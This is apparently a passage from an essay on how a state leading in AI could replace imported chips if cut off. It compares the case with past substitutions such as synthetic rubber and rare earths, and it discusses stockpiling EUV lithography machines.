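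A leading state that lost access to advanced chips would still need the computing they provide. It could ration its chips, run existing processors for longer, or write more efficient software. It could also make more of the older chips that its own fabs can produce, though these would use more electricity for the same work.

The leading state also starts with a large stock of AI processors, which, unlike petrol, last for years. Suppose it owns 10 million and a million wear out each year. If its own fabs can make a million a year, it can keep all its data centres running indefinitely without any imports, but it can't expand them. A rival with half as many processors, adding 40% to its stock each year, would catch up in about two years. The leader might therefore need to replace only a fraction of its present imports to withstand a cut-off, but could need to replace nearly all of them to stay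 ahead in AI.

### How chipmaking compares

Governments spent heavily in all three cases, so money doesn't explain why some replacements came so much faster than others. The table compares other conditions.

| Import | Process already proven | Raw material at home | Other friendly suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rubber, United States | Mostly | Yes, oil and grain | Very few | Synthetic met most needs in about 28 months |
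| Russian gas, Germany | Yes | Very little | Several | New supplies and lower use made up the loss within a year |
| Lighter rare earths, Japan | Yes, mainly in China | No | Australia | China's overall share fell from 90% to 60% in eight years |
| Dysprosium and terbium, Japan | Yes, mainly in China | No | Almost none until 2025 | Still nearly all from China |
| EUV machines, any leader | Only by ASML and its suppliers | Mostly | None | No replacement yet |

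The United States already meets several of these conditions for making chips. It has money, silicon, and fabs in Arizona with experienced TSMC staff. If a war or blockade cut it off from Taiwan, it could probably still buy from ASML, Zeiss and the Japanese companies that make chip materials, and they would have good reason to help. Its position would then be a little like the rubber programme's, where companies mainly had to build more of something they understood. But a new fab takes years to build, and the design of the manufacturing process for the newest chips would still be in Taiwan.

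Losing the allies' help would be far worse. Standard Oil's patents described how to make Buna S, a synthetic rubber, and chemists could check a new batch in the laboratory. Nobody outside Zeiss has comparable instructions for making an EUV mirror, as China's EUV team has found.

A leading state could gain some protection by stockpiling EUV machines now, as Field argues the United States should have done with rubber. Fifty machines at $380 million each would cost $19 billion, just over 2% of what the United States spends on data centres and their equipment in a year. The state would also have to store spare parts and train its own people to maintain the machines without ASML's engineers. Getting the machines would be harder, because ASML makes only about 50 a year and chipmakers want to use all of them immediately.
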